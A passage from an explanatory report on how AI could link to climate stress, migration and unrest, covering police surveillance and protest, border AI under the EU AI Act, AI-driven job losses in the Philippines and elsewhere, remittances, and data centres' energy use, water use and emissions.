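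With every variable in standard deviations, the researchers estimated the weather effect (β₂) at about 0.92 in a prefecture with average police AI, and the change in that effect per standard deviation of police AI (β₃) at about −0.23. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI than average, the weather effect was therefore about 0.69, a quarter smaller. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce the weather effect. Neither did facial recognition bought by other government departments, which makes it less likely that the result arose simply because well-run or wealthy places had both more AI and fewer protests.

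The estimate is so imprecise that the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half. The study uses weather that affects whether a crowd gathers on a particular day, so it does not show how surveillance changes the response to a long drought. It also does not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Still, it is much better evidence than a scenario, and it suggests that surveillance suppresses protest, at least in the short run.

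Fewer protests do not necessarily make a society more stable. People may be just as angry about a failed harvest but too afraid to gather, and a government that sees no protests may not realise that its food aid has gone missing. Quarterly data cannot show whether this anger breaks out years later. But since that unrest may never come, it should not be counted as evidence that surveillance destabilises a society.

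Bosetti and Peri's results suggest that emigration relieves tensions at home. If so, border surveillance that stops migrants from crossing might make the destination country calmer and the country of origin less stable.

Better detection could also increase alarm in a destination country. If 1,000 people cross each month and new towers help patrols catch 600 of them instead of 400, the official figures will show a 50% increase even though no more people are crossing. Massey describes a similar cycle in the United States in Princeton University's *Tighter enforcement along the U.S.-Mexico border backfired, researchers find* (2016). Rising arrests seemed to prove that an "illegal invasion" was under way, and this justified more money for enforcement, which led to more arrests. AI could speed up such a cycle, although this one happened without it.

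### The case for the technology

Surveillance can save lives. A camera that alerts a patrol to a group of migrants can also show a person dying of thirst, and a drone can find a sinking boat that no ship has seen. Exertion seems to kill people in the Arizona desert, so reaching them a few hours earlier could make a large difference. Whether surveillance leads to rescue depends on what officials do with the information. In 2022 Human Rights Watch and Border Forensics, a research group, argued that aerial surveillance by Frontex, the EU's border agency, had helped Libyan forces intercept migrants and return them to abuse.

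Software could also speed up asylum decisions. Applicants may wait years for an answer, often without the right to work, so sorting documents or translating testimony faster would help honest applicants as well as governments. The case for software is strongest when it handles routine work and a person can correct it, and much weaker when a secret score determines who gets a full hearing, because applicants cannot challenge mistakes in a score they never see.

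Some supporters of border surveillance believe that voters accept more legal migration when they think their government controls the border. This is plausible, since the Dutch voters who moved to the right before any asylum seekers arrived were reacting to a policy that their municipalities could not refuse. But a government can show control with an orderly visa scheme as well as with cameras, and Massey's cycle suggests that visible enforcement can increase the public's sense of disorder. The supporters' argument would be more convincing if governments that had invested in surveillance had then admitted more people legally.

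Border surveillance also raises privacy concerns, for residents as well as migrants. One American tool for tracking social media keeps personal information for 75 years, according to New America. A government that has built a system to identify migrants can use it on anyone, and the study of China suggests that doing so might reduce protest.

### What European law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act classes most uses of AI in migration as high-risk. These include lie detectors, tools that assess the risk a traveller poses, tools that help officials decide asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people at borders. American policy, by contrast, treats a surveillance tower that only detects people as harmless to their rights. Under the EU Act, software that only checks travel documents is exempt. High-risk systems remain legal, but their makers must test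 their accuracy and manage their risks, and people must be able to oversee them.

The EU's AI Act has substantial exemptions. It does not cover systems that governments use solely for national security, and its restrictions on live facial recognition in public places do not apply in border control areas. Two people must normally confirm a remote biometric match before officials act on it, but a government may waive this requirement for border control if it is disproportionate under that government's law. High-risk migration systems go into a section of the EU's register that the public cannot see. The high-risk list leaves out software that forecasts how many migrants will arrive, even though a government could use such forecasts to decide where to send patrols.

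The main duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers migration. Older systems have longer to comply, and Article 111 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* allows even more time for the EU's own large databases.

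| AI system | Date by which the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| New systems for migration and border control | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems for public authorities already in use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if their design changes significantly |
| Components of the EU's large databases in use before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |

The Act's bans, such as the one on certain manipulative systems, have applied since February 2025. But a border force that switches on a new surveillance tower in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before having to meet the high-risk rules.

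## Job loss from AI in countries under climate stress

In the invented example of the millet family, the daughter lost her translation job to an AI system, and without her wage her father and brother set off for the border. For this to happen often, AI would have to be taking jobs already, and those jobs would have to support families under climate stress. Most of the evidence on AI and jobs comes from rich countries, where employers adopted AI earlier and governments keep better records.

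### What AI has done to jobs so far

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an update of a study first released a year earlier, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could speed up or take over the tasks involved. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if they had kept pace with the rest. That shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

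Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not to assist with them. Total employment in the sample still rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the shortfall. The shortfall shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT was released, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys than in their payroll sample.

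In Denmark, by contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) ruled out an average effect of chatbots on pay or hours of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations, including customer support and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the technology arrived. They also found a decline in young workers in exposed occupations, as in America, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted chatbots.

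This seriously weakens the argument that AI caused the decline, but the Danish data end in December 2024, and AI systems have become far more capable since then. Comparing firms can also miss part of the effect. A company without chatbots may still hire fewer junior workers because it expects to need fewer soon, or because it now buys the work from an agency that uses AI.

Evidence from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement a little. In *Generative AI*, written for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that French firms' permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, although total employment does not differ between heavy users of AI and other firms. In the United States, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant increase in graduate unemployment in the summer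 of 2026, even after adding people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe an estimate that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied. The researchers who made the estimate caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the gap.

Young people in exposed occupations are finding it harder to get a first job in at least three rich countries, though total employment has held up. AI is a plausible but unproven cause. Freelancers may have done worse than employees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research that found demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine learning programmers rose by 24%. The daughter's situation is closer to that of these freelancers than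 to that of the workers in the payroll records, since people in poorer countries can sell translation online to clients anywhere.

### Call centres and data work

Companies in rich countries pay people elsewhere to answer customers, process invoices and label data. If AI does this work instead, the countries where those people live can lose jobs without adopting any AI themselves. Earlier automation has had a similar effect. *Robots and Reshoring* (Marius Faber, 2020) found that industrial robots in the United States reduced employment in the parts of Mexico that depended on exporting to American firms.

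The Philippines is a good test case because it has a very large outsourcing industry and had more disaster displacement in 2025 than any other country. Its outsourcing firms employed about 1.9 million people that year, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), a Straits Times article by the economist J.C. Punongbayan. *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market* (Cucio and Hennig, 2025), an International Monetary Fund paper, classes these workers as highly exposed to AI and easy to replace. It also cites a 2017 International Labour Organization (ILO) estimate that 89% of the industry's workers were at high risk of automation, which would be about 1.7 million people at the industry's 2025 size.

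Job losses matter more in a country where many new workers need jobs. About 1.7 million people entered the Philippine labour force in the year to July 2025, up from 1.25 million a year earlier, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippine employment dips to 94.7% in July amid surge of new workers* (2025). The outsourcing industry's association, IBPAP (2026), expects the industry to have between 1.85 and 2.14 million jobs in 2028, down from the 2.5 million it originally planned.

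| Case | Jobs lost or never created, per year | Share of 1.7 million entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Employment falls to the association's low projection by 2028 | 17,000 lost | 1% |
| Employment reaches the high projection but misses the original target | 120,000 never created | 7% |
| Employment falls to the low projection, measured against the original target | 217,000 lost or never created | 13% |
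| Every job that the ILO put at high risk disappears over ten years | 169,000 lost | 10% |

With the lower figure of 1.25 million entrants, each share would be about a third larger. The number of entrants also fluctuates. Metrobank's *Philippine jobless rate rises to 6%, highest in four years* reports that around 3.7 million more people had joined the labour force by July 2026, of whom 1.33 million were aged 15 to 24. The national statistician attributed the rise in unemployment that month mainly to this influx.

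A loss equal to a tenth of each year's entrants would strain the labour market but not cause it to collapse. The ILO case is also a poor forecast, because its estimate measured what software could do in principle and predates chatbots. The industry has grown since then. The 2022 plan reported in The Philippine Star's *IT-BPM revenue to double by 2028* (2022) started from about 1.4 million workers, so employment rose by roughly half a million while generative AI was spreading.

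The missed target had causes other than AI. BusinessWorld's *AI, global competition force Philippines’ IT-BPM industry to cut targets* (2026) cites foreign competition as well as AI. Punongbayan thinks the old target was too ambitious, since it would have required growth of 9.6% a year. He adds that American politicians want to discourage companies from sending call-centre work abroad, which could make clients hesitate.

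*The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) argues that the industry's revenue is outgrowing its employment. In 2023 revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2%. The paper's figures for 2025 are 5% and 4.4%, a smaller gap, so most of the slowdown in job growth up to then accompanied slower revenue growth. Only the forecast for 2026, with revenue up 5.3% and jobs up 3.6%, shows employment growth clearly lagging. AI could also be slowing revenue growth if clients now use it to do the work themselves.

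Official totals may miss some job losses because Philippine employers can place workers on "floating status" for up to six months, during which they have no work but are still formally employed. Ammachchi reports an allegation that one American company did this to at least 1,500 call-centre staff. However, the workers who complained attributed it to a client ending its contract, not to AI.

Few farmers who lose their crops go straight into call-centre work. The work requires good English, and Cucio and Hennig find that the Filipinos most exposed to AI are young, urban and college-educated, while most workers have only a high-school diploma. A farming family is more likely to rely on call-centre wages sent home by a child who went to school in town. A failure to create planned jobs may affect these families more than cuts to existing ones. The 2022 plan promised 1.1 million new jobs, 54% of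 them in the "countryside", a term the industry tends to use for everywhere outside greater Manila.

Outsourcing workers are also only about 3% of the Philippine workforce, and most countries under severe climate stress have a much smaller outsourcing industry. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, less than a third of the share in rich ones, according to the press release carried in Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). Chatbots can't do farm work such as weeding millet, and the poverty that makes a district vulnerable to drought also means it has fewer office jobs to lose.

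### Money from relatives abroad

Families also depend on remittances, the money that migrants send home. In the Philippines, remittances bring in about as much as outsourcing, which Cucio and Hennig put at 7.4% of national income in 2023. Remittances are especially valuable under climate stress because a relative abroad still earns a wage when the harvest at home fails.

In *Are Remittances Insurance?* (2007), Dean Yang and HwaJung Choi measured how much remittances make up for lost income. Families might receive more money from abroad in bad years for many reasons, so they used local rainfall to isolate changes in income unrelated to the migrant. When income fell in families with a member abroad, extra remittances replaced about 60% of the loss. Families without anyone abroad had to cut their spending.

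Losing this insurance is one of the clearest ways AI and climate stress could amplify each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a son abroad usually sends his family $1,000 a year. If a drought destroys $500 of their crops and he sends an extra $300, the family is $200 worse off. If he loses his job in a year of good rain, the family is $1,000 worse off. If both happen in the same year, the family is $1,500 worse off, which is $300 more than the two separate losses combined, because he can no longer send the extra $300.

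This mechanism is sound, but there is little sign yet that AI has triggered it. AI has mainly put office jobs under pressure, while many migrants from poorer countries clean houses, work in construction, care for the sick or crew ships. Self-driving vehicles and robots that can work on building sites would threaten far more of these migrants' jobs than chatbots do.

Remittances have also survived worse shocks than this one. In April 2020 the World Bank expected the pandemic to cut remittances to low- and middle-income countries by about 20% that year, but the recorded fall was 1.6%. The true fall was probably larger, because closed borders led some migrants to send money through banks instead of carrying cash, which added to the official figures. Even so, many migrants evidently kept sending money during a severe recession. A lasting loss of jobs would be harder to bear, because migrants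 could not live on savings until employers rehired them.

### Machines in place of migrants

A country that keeps migrants out may find machines to do their work, leaving it less reason to admit them later. The best-studied case is the end of the *bracero* programme, an agreement that brought Mexican men to American farms for seasonal work from 1942 to 1964, nearly half a million a year at its height. The US government ended it partly because it hoped farmers would hire Americans at better wages.

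In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel tested whether that happened. They compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none. Wages and employment of American farm workers rose no faster in the states that lost the most Mexican workers. Farmers bought machines where suitable ones existed. A mechanical tomato harvester was already available, and by the end of the 1960s machines were picking almost all of California's canning tomatoes. Farmers grew less of the crops that had no suitable machine, such as asparagus and strawberries.

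Shmuel San (2023) found that inventors also responded, with patents increasing after 1964 for technologies used on the crops that had depended most on braceros. This makes the loss of migrant work more lasting, because a farmer who has bought a harvester and planted the tough-skinned tomatoes it needs no longer wants the workers, even if the government reopens the border within a year.

Two uses of AI could therefore reinforce each other in the cascade. Automated surveillance makes it harder for seasonal workers to cross the border, farms run short of labour, and AI helps to build machines that can pick soft fruit that earlier machines would crush. People in a dry district would then lose both their route to seasonal work and the work itself. Each step is plausible, and the bracero study supports the middle one well. But the study covers one legal change in one country, and Mexico in 1964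 had a growing economy that could employ many of the men who stayed. The machines of the 1960s also did not permanently close American farming to migrants, since undocumented workers later took many of the remaining jobs.

Care work has proved much harder to automate. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied nursing homes in Japan, a country with many old people and few immigrants. Homes that adopted robots, for instance to lift or monitor residents, employed more care workers, mostly on flexible contracts. The robots seem to have made the work easier and helped homes keep their staff. If this holds elsewhere, ageing countries will still need carers from abroad, and visa rules will affect whether those carers can come more than automation will.

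### Does job loss lead to unrest?

The World Bank warns that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next 10 to 15 years, while their economies are on course to create only about 400 million jobs. SunStar's *1.2B people in developing nations to enter workforce over next decade* quotes the Bank's view that, without investment, the "predictable" consequences include irregular migration and conflict. The gap of 800 million jobs would exist without AI and is far larger than any job loss AI has caused so far.

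The consequences of job loss are less predictable than the World Bank suggests. In *Do Working Men Rebel?* (2011), Eli Berman and colleagues compared unemployment with insurgent attacks across districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines. Attacks on government and allied forces were less common where unemployment was higher, which is the opposite of what we would expect if idle young men joined rebellions. Attacks that killed civilians had no clear relationship with unemployment. There may be fewer attacks on these forces in poor areas because the authorities can more easily pay for tips about insurgents there. Tight security may also both prevent attacks and damage the local economy. The evidence linking lost farm income to conflict is stronger, but it concerns harvests rather than office jobs.

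England's Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 are a clearer case of machines causing unrest. Farm labourers across the country burned barns, broke machines and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Threshing grain by hand had been their main winter work, and the new threshing machines did it with far fewer people. *Rage Against the Machines* (2020), by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, used newspaper advertisements for farm sales to identify parishes that had the machines. Riots were about twice as common in those parishes.

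Farmers might have bought machines where labourers were already troublesome, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Heavy soil suits wheat, the grain the machines threshed best, and should otherwise have had little influence on rioting. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots, which suggests that the machines were a cause. The effect was smaller where labourers could find other work nearby, and larger where landowners had enclosed the common land, leaving poor families without a place to graze a cow or gather fuel.

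These results show that labour-saving technology can cause unrest, and that its effect depends on what else people have to live on. The riots also followed poor harvests, so the same families were hurt by both machines and bad weather. The study does not measure how much this combination contributed to the riots.

Job loss from AI is unlikely to follow this pattern closely. A threshing machine took away a whole village's winter work at once, and it stood in a neighbour's barn, where a crowd could break it with hammers. Someone in Cebu who gets no reply to a call centre application may never know whether AI was the reason. Those who miss out are scattered across a city, and the software runs in another country. English labourers also had no vote, so rioting was one of the few ways they could put pressure on anyone.

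More recent evidence is about voting rather than unrest. In *Individual Vulnerability to Industrial Robot Adoption Increases Support for the Radical Right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied 13 western European countries from 1999 to 2015. A person's current job doesn't reliably show how much robots have affected them, because a displaced factory worker may now be driving a van. The researchers therefore estimated which job each person would probably have held before robots spread, and combined this with how easily robots could do that job and how fast the country was adopting robots. People with higher exposure were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for attitudes such as nativism.

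The result may well apply to AI in rich countries, where it would matter to migrants who want to enter. It applies much less clearly to the countries they leave, many of which have no comparable party. Robots also displaced mainly industrial workers, often middle-aged men, while the job losses attributed to AI so far have fallen on young people looking for office work. Nobody yet knows whether that group will turn to the right, the left or away from politics.

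One reason to worry more about AI than about threshing machines is that it could block the careers of educated young people in capital cities, who are well placed to organise protests and may be angrier than farm labourers who never expected a career. The movement that brought down Bangladesh's government in 2024 began with students who objected to quotas for civil-service jobs. AI had nothing to do with that dispute, and the movement grew in large part because the government killed protesters. But the case suggests that a shortage of good first jobs is more likely to contribute to mass protest than to armed conflict.

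### How AI could help poor countries adapt

The opposing case is that AI will do poor countries more good than harm. Districts hit by drought are usually short of agronomists, doctors, engineers and vets, who take decades to train. If a phone can supply part of their knowledge at almost no cost, farmers may learn which seed survives a late rain or why their goats are dying. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) calls AI a rare path to prosperity at a time when development has slowed to its weakest pace in 75 years. The report says AI could let developing countries achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments quickly improve electricity, internet access, skills and institutions.

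That condition is hard to meet, but some of the evidence behind the optimism is good. Punongbayan cites a 2025 experiment in which an AI assistant helped customer-support staff, most of them in the Philippines, resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the least experienced gaining most. An assistant that brings beginners closer to experts' level could help an outsourcing firm win contracts and hire more people, but it could also let the firm serve the same clients with fewer staff.

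Most evidence on farm advice predates AI. In 2019, Raissa Fabregas, Michael Kremer and Frank Schilbach reviewed trials of advice sent by phone and found that it raised yields by about 4%. The gain per farmer is small, but the advice is cheap to send, and a system that answers questions in the farmer's own language might do better than a text message.

AI advice can also do harm. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave several hundred small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser over WhatsApp. On average, it made no difference. Owners who had been doing well improved their results by about 15%, but those who had been struggling did about 8% worse, apparently because they asked for help with harder problems. Families whose farms are failing might be more like the struggling owners than the successful ones.

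Job losses from AI may arrive before the gains. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* (2026) describes a joint ILO and World Bank study of 135 countries. The study found that workers in developing countries whose jobs AI could automate tend to be online already, so AI can displace them fairly soon, while workers whom AI could help often lack a reliable connection. A woman working in a city could lose her job years before her parents' village has a signal good enough to ask a chatbot about growing millet.

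## AI's own energy use, water use and emissions

AI systems run in data centres, buildings full of computers that use electricity day and night. The effect of their emissions on climate stress is easier to quantify than any other link in the cascade.

### How much electricity AI uses

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The world used 28,600 TWh that year, according to the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres' share was about 1.7%. Their consumption grew by 17% in 2025, compared with 3% for electricity as a whole. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world total.

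Much of the electricity data centres use has nothing to do with AI, since they also store photographs, process payments and stream films. The best available guide to AI's share is the electricity used by AI-focused data centres, which contain many specialised chips. IEA (2026) expects these centres to use about 465 TWh in 2030, just over three times as much as in 2025. That implies about 150 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of the world's electricity.

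Ordinary chatbot questions account for very little of data centres' electricity use. Google estimated in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours. The IEA calculated that ten billion questions a day, about as many as all internet searches, would use 3.6 TWh a year at a generous 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use. Most of the capacity that companies are building must therefore be for other work, such as training models, generating video or running agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some of this work uses hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer. Companies have not disclosed how they will divide their capacity among these uses, which makes AI's future electricity use hard to forecast.

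### From electricity to warming

Two multiplications turn electricity into an estimate of warming:

emissions = electricity × carbon intensity

warming = emissions × 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2

Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that power stations release for each unit of electricity. The figure of 0.45 °C is the best estimate in the IPCC's 2021 assessment, which found that warming rises almost in proportion to all the CO2 people have ever emitted. The likely range is 0.27 °C to 0.63 °C. For 2025 the calculation goes as follows:

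1. Data centres used 485 TWh, which is 485 billion kilowatt-hours.
2. At 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, a round figure slightly below the recent world average, they caused 194 million tonnes of emissions.
3. That is 0.194 billion tonnes. Divided by 1,000 billion and multiplied by 0.45 °C, it gives about 0.00009 °C.

One year of emissions from the world's data centres therefore warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, and AI-focused data centres contribute about a third of that. The emissions estimate used here is close to the IEA's. The agency expects data centres' emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, which implies about 175 million tonnes now.

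Each year's emissions add to the warming caused by those of earlier years. If emissions rose steadily from 175 to 350 million tonnes over ten years, they would total about 2.6 billion tonnes and cause about 0.001 °C of warming. The world is on course for at least 2.4 °C this century, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a Carbon Brief article on the International Energy Agency's latest outlook. An extra 0.001 °C would change the risk of armed conflict by far too little for any study to detect.

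This arithmetic would make almost any single source of emissions look harmless. Data centres cause about as much CO2 as Argentina's fossil fuel use, and climate change is the sum of many sources of that size. That is a good reason to cut data centres' emissions along with everyone else's, but it isn't evidence that AI noticeably worsens the droughts at the start of the cascade.

### What the calculation leaves out

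Making the chips also causes emissions. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an expert assessment funded by the German research ministry, collects estimates of hardware's share. Hardware accounted for 11% of total emissions for one large model from the French company Mistral, and for 22% of the emissions from developing an earlier model called BLOOM. If those shares are typical, adding hardware to an estimate that leaves it out would raise the estimate by about 12% to 28%. Hardware's share may grow as electricity becomes cleaner, and newer chips are also harder to make. Emissions from producing one of Google's AI chips nearly doubled between the 2020 and 2024 versions.

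A larger uncertainty comes from using average carbon intensity. If a region's dams and nuclear reactors are already running at full output, a new data centre's electricity must come from plants with spare capacity, which often burn coal or gas. Coal power releases about 1 kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour. Even if coal had powered every data centre in 2025, their emissions that year would have caused about 0.0002 °C of warming.

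Some developers in the United States are planning their own gas plants because a grid connection would take years. The IEA expects such plants to supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. If 27 gigawatts of these plants ran continuously for a year, they would generate about 237 TWh and, at half a kilogram of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, emit nearly 120 million tonnes. Gas plants can run for decades, so they could keep emitting long after grid connections become available. However, only about a fifth of the US projects had begun clearing land or building when the agency checked satellite images.

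Technology companies also have contracts for renewable electricity equivalent to almost half of data centres' current consumption, according to the IEA. Such a contract reduces emissions only if it leads to a wind or solar farm that nobody would otherwise have built. Solar farms also cannot supply data centres at night without storage.

Growth in AI's energy use could matter more than any of these omissions. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen by about 90% a year, yet total consumption keeps rising because people use AI more often and for more energy-intensive tasks. Shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections will probably limit growth until about 2030. The IEA considers its projections beyond then much less certain. Even if emissions over the next ten years were ten times as high as in the calculation above, they would cause only about 0.01 °C of warming.

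### Water in dry places

Data centres use water directly, to cool their computers, and indirectly, because many power stations need it too. Estimates differ enormously depending on what researchers count. Google reports 0.26 millilitres for a median Gemini prompt, while Mistral reports 45 millilitres for an answer of about 300 words. Schön and colleagues explain that Google's figure covers only on-site cooling, whereas Mistral's includes indirect use. One study estimated that training GPT-3, an early language model, used 5.4 million litres in total, including 700,000 for on-site cooling.

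The same study projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water a year by 2027. That is about half of what the United Kingdom withdraws, but less than 0.2% of the roughly 4,000 billion cubic metres that people withdraw worldwide. The harm depends more on where the water is taken than on the world total, because plentiful water in one region doesn't relieve a shortage in another. Chip factories can also add to local shortages, since a large one can use 38 million litres a day, more than many data centres.

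In Uruguay, a planned data centre became part of the politics of a drought. The 2023 drought was the country's worst in 74 years, and the authorities added salty water from an estuary to Montevideo's drinking supply. People were already protesting when figures emerged for a data centre that Google planned nearby. It would have used 7.6 million litres of water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home, The Guardian reported that July. A researcher obtained the figures from the environment ministry only through legal action.

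Google had not yet built the data centre, so Uruguayans were reacting to the water they expected it to use, much as Dutch voters reacted to asylum seekers who had not arrived. Many also blamed the farms and pulp mills that already used most of the country's water, so the protests would have happened without Google. The company later redesigned the project to use air cooling, which saves water but usually takes more electricity, so reducing local water use this way can slightly worsen climate change.

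### Electricity prices and opposition to data centres

New demand for electricity can push prices up or down. Where a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer helps to pay its fixed costs, and other customers may pay less. Where supply is tight, the region needs new power stations and lines, and bills may rise. The IEA warns that bills are more likely to rise in some places because companies can build data centres faster than utilities can build the infrastructure to supply them.

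This seems to have happened in the eastern United States. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand is high. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. The market's independent monitor simulated the second auction without data centres and attributed $9.3 billion of the cost to existing and expected ones. That is about $140 for each of the region's 67 million people, although businesses pay part of it.

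Between April and June 2025, local opponents in the United States blocked or delayed 20 data-centre projects worth an estimated $98 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by the IEA. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so the amount of investment lost may be smaller. Construction has continued despite attempts to pause or ban it. In late 2026, IIR News Intelligence's *IEA Report* page listed $160 billion of American data-centre projects due to start in the fourth quarter.

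Residents often have to respond to plans that are much larger than anything likely to be built. By January 2026, large customers waiting for a grid connection in Texas, mostly data centres, had asked for more than 230 gigawatts. The state's record peak demand was 85 gigawatts. The 140 data centres proposed in the United Kingdom could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Many of these projects will never happen, because developers may request more power than they need or apply in several places.

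This opposition has mostly consisted of planning objections, lawsuits and peaceful protest, which hardly count as political instability. It is also strongest in rich countries, far from the districts where drought most threatens livelihoods. But opposition and drought coincided in Uruguay, and this could happen more often if companies build in dry countries with weak water supplies and keep their plans secret.

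### Indirect effects

AI could affect the climate more by changing other industries than through its own electricity use. Schön and colleagues use the term "systemic environmental risks" for harms that come mainly from how people build AI into the economy and less from the resources it uses directly. One of their three case studies is about oil and gas companies, which use AI to find and extract fuel more cheaply.

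Suppose, with invented numbers, that oil sells for $55 a barrel and a field costs $60 a barrel to operate, so nobody pumps it. If software cuts the cost to $50, the field opens. The extra supply lowers the oil price, which leads some other producers to pump less but also leads people to burn more oil in total. World emissions therefore rise, but by less than the emissions from burning this field's oil.

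A rebound effect works in a similar way. When something becomes more efficient, it also becomes cheaper or easier, so people do more of it. In Pérez-Ortiz's example of self-driving cars, travel would have to rise by about 27% to cancel the 21% cut in operating emissions per mile. Estimates in the studies she cites range from 2% to 47% more household driving, so the change in operating emissions could be anywhere from a 19% fall to a 16% rise.

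AI could also raise energy use by making economies grow faster. The IEA estimates that this would increase world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. Most of the growth would be in rich countries' service sectors, which need relatively little energy.

Schön and colleagues did not add up these indirect effects, and their evidence would not allow it. They reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six experts, two for each case study, to illustrate how the harms might occur. Their assessment helps identify what to measure, but it cannot show whether the indirect harm is larger than the direct emissions.

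### Emissions that AI could save

AI can also reduce emissions, for example by running factories and buildings more efficiently or fitting more wind power onto an existing grid. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of the world's final consumption. In 2025 the agency estimated that AI could cut emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, four times what it now expects data centres to emit that year. Both estimates assume that industries adopt AI widely. Energy companies told the agency that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle to adoption, and fragmented data is another.

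Other estimates are higher. Nicholas Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, calculated that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, road transport, and meat and dairy. Much of this reduction depends on their assumptions about how much AI would speed up adoption of products such as electric cars and meat substitutes. A 2023 report by Google and the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) suggested that AI could cut world emissions by 5% to 10% by 2030. That range is based on BCG's experience with its own clients, which is poor evidence for a worldwide estimate, and both companies sell AI services.

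| Estimate | Size | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres' emissions in 2025 | 175 to 194 million tonnes | Fairly firm, though it depends on the carbon intensity of their electricity |
| Data centres' emissions in 2035 (IEA) | About 350 million tonnes | Uncertain, especially for the years after 2030 |
| Extra energy demand from AI-driven growth in 2035 (IEA) | 1% to 4% | Weak, because it relies on forecasts of AI's effect on the economy |
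| Savings from existing uses of AI in 2035 (IEA) | 1.4 billion tonnes | Reasonable as a technical potential, weak as a forecast |
| Savings in three sectors by 2035 (Stern and colleagues) | 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year | Weak, because it relies on assumed rates of adoption |
| Savings across the world by 2030 (Google and BCG) | 5% to 10% of emissions | Very weak |

The table's estimates of harm are more certain than its estimates of savings, because electricity use is easier to measure than avoided emissions. The potential savings are larger, but nobody has shown that they are happening on anything like this scale, and faster growth or cheaper oil could cancel part of them. Even a full saving of 1.4 billion tonnes would prevent only about 0.0006 °C of warming for each year it lasted. In the IEA's analysis, energy policy and the choice of energy technology affect demand much more than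 any economic growth that AI brings.

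## What weakens the links: safety nets, forecasts and early payments

Cutting emissions takes decades to reduce climate stress, but governments can weaken the effects of that stress on violence and displacement within a few years. The best evidence for this comes from government programmes meant to reduce poverty rather than prevent unrest.

### Three programmes and one research design

Burke and colleagues single out three studies that use a similar method to assess support programmes. Each tests whether bad weather does less harm once a programme begins, and compares places that benefited with places that did not.

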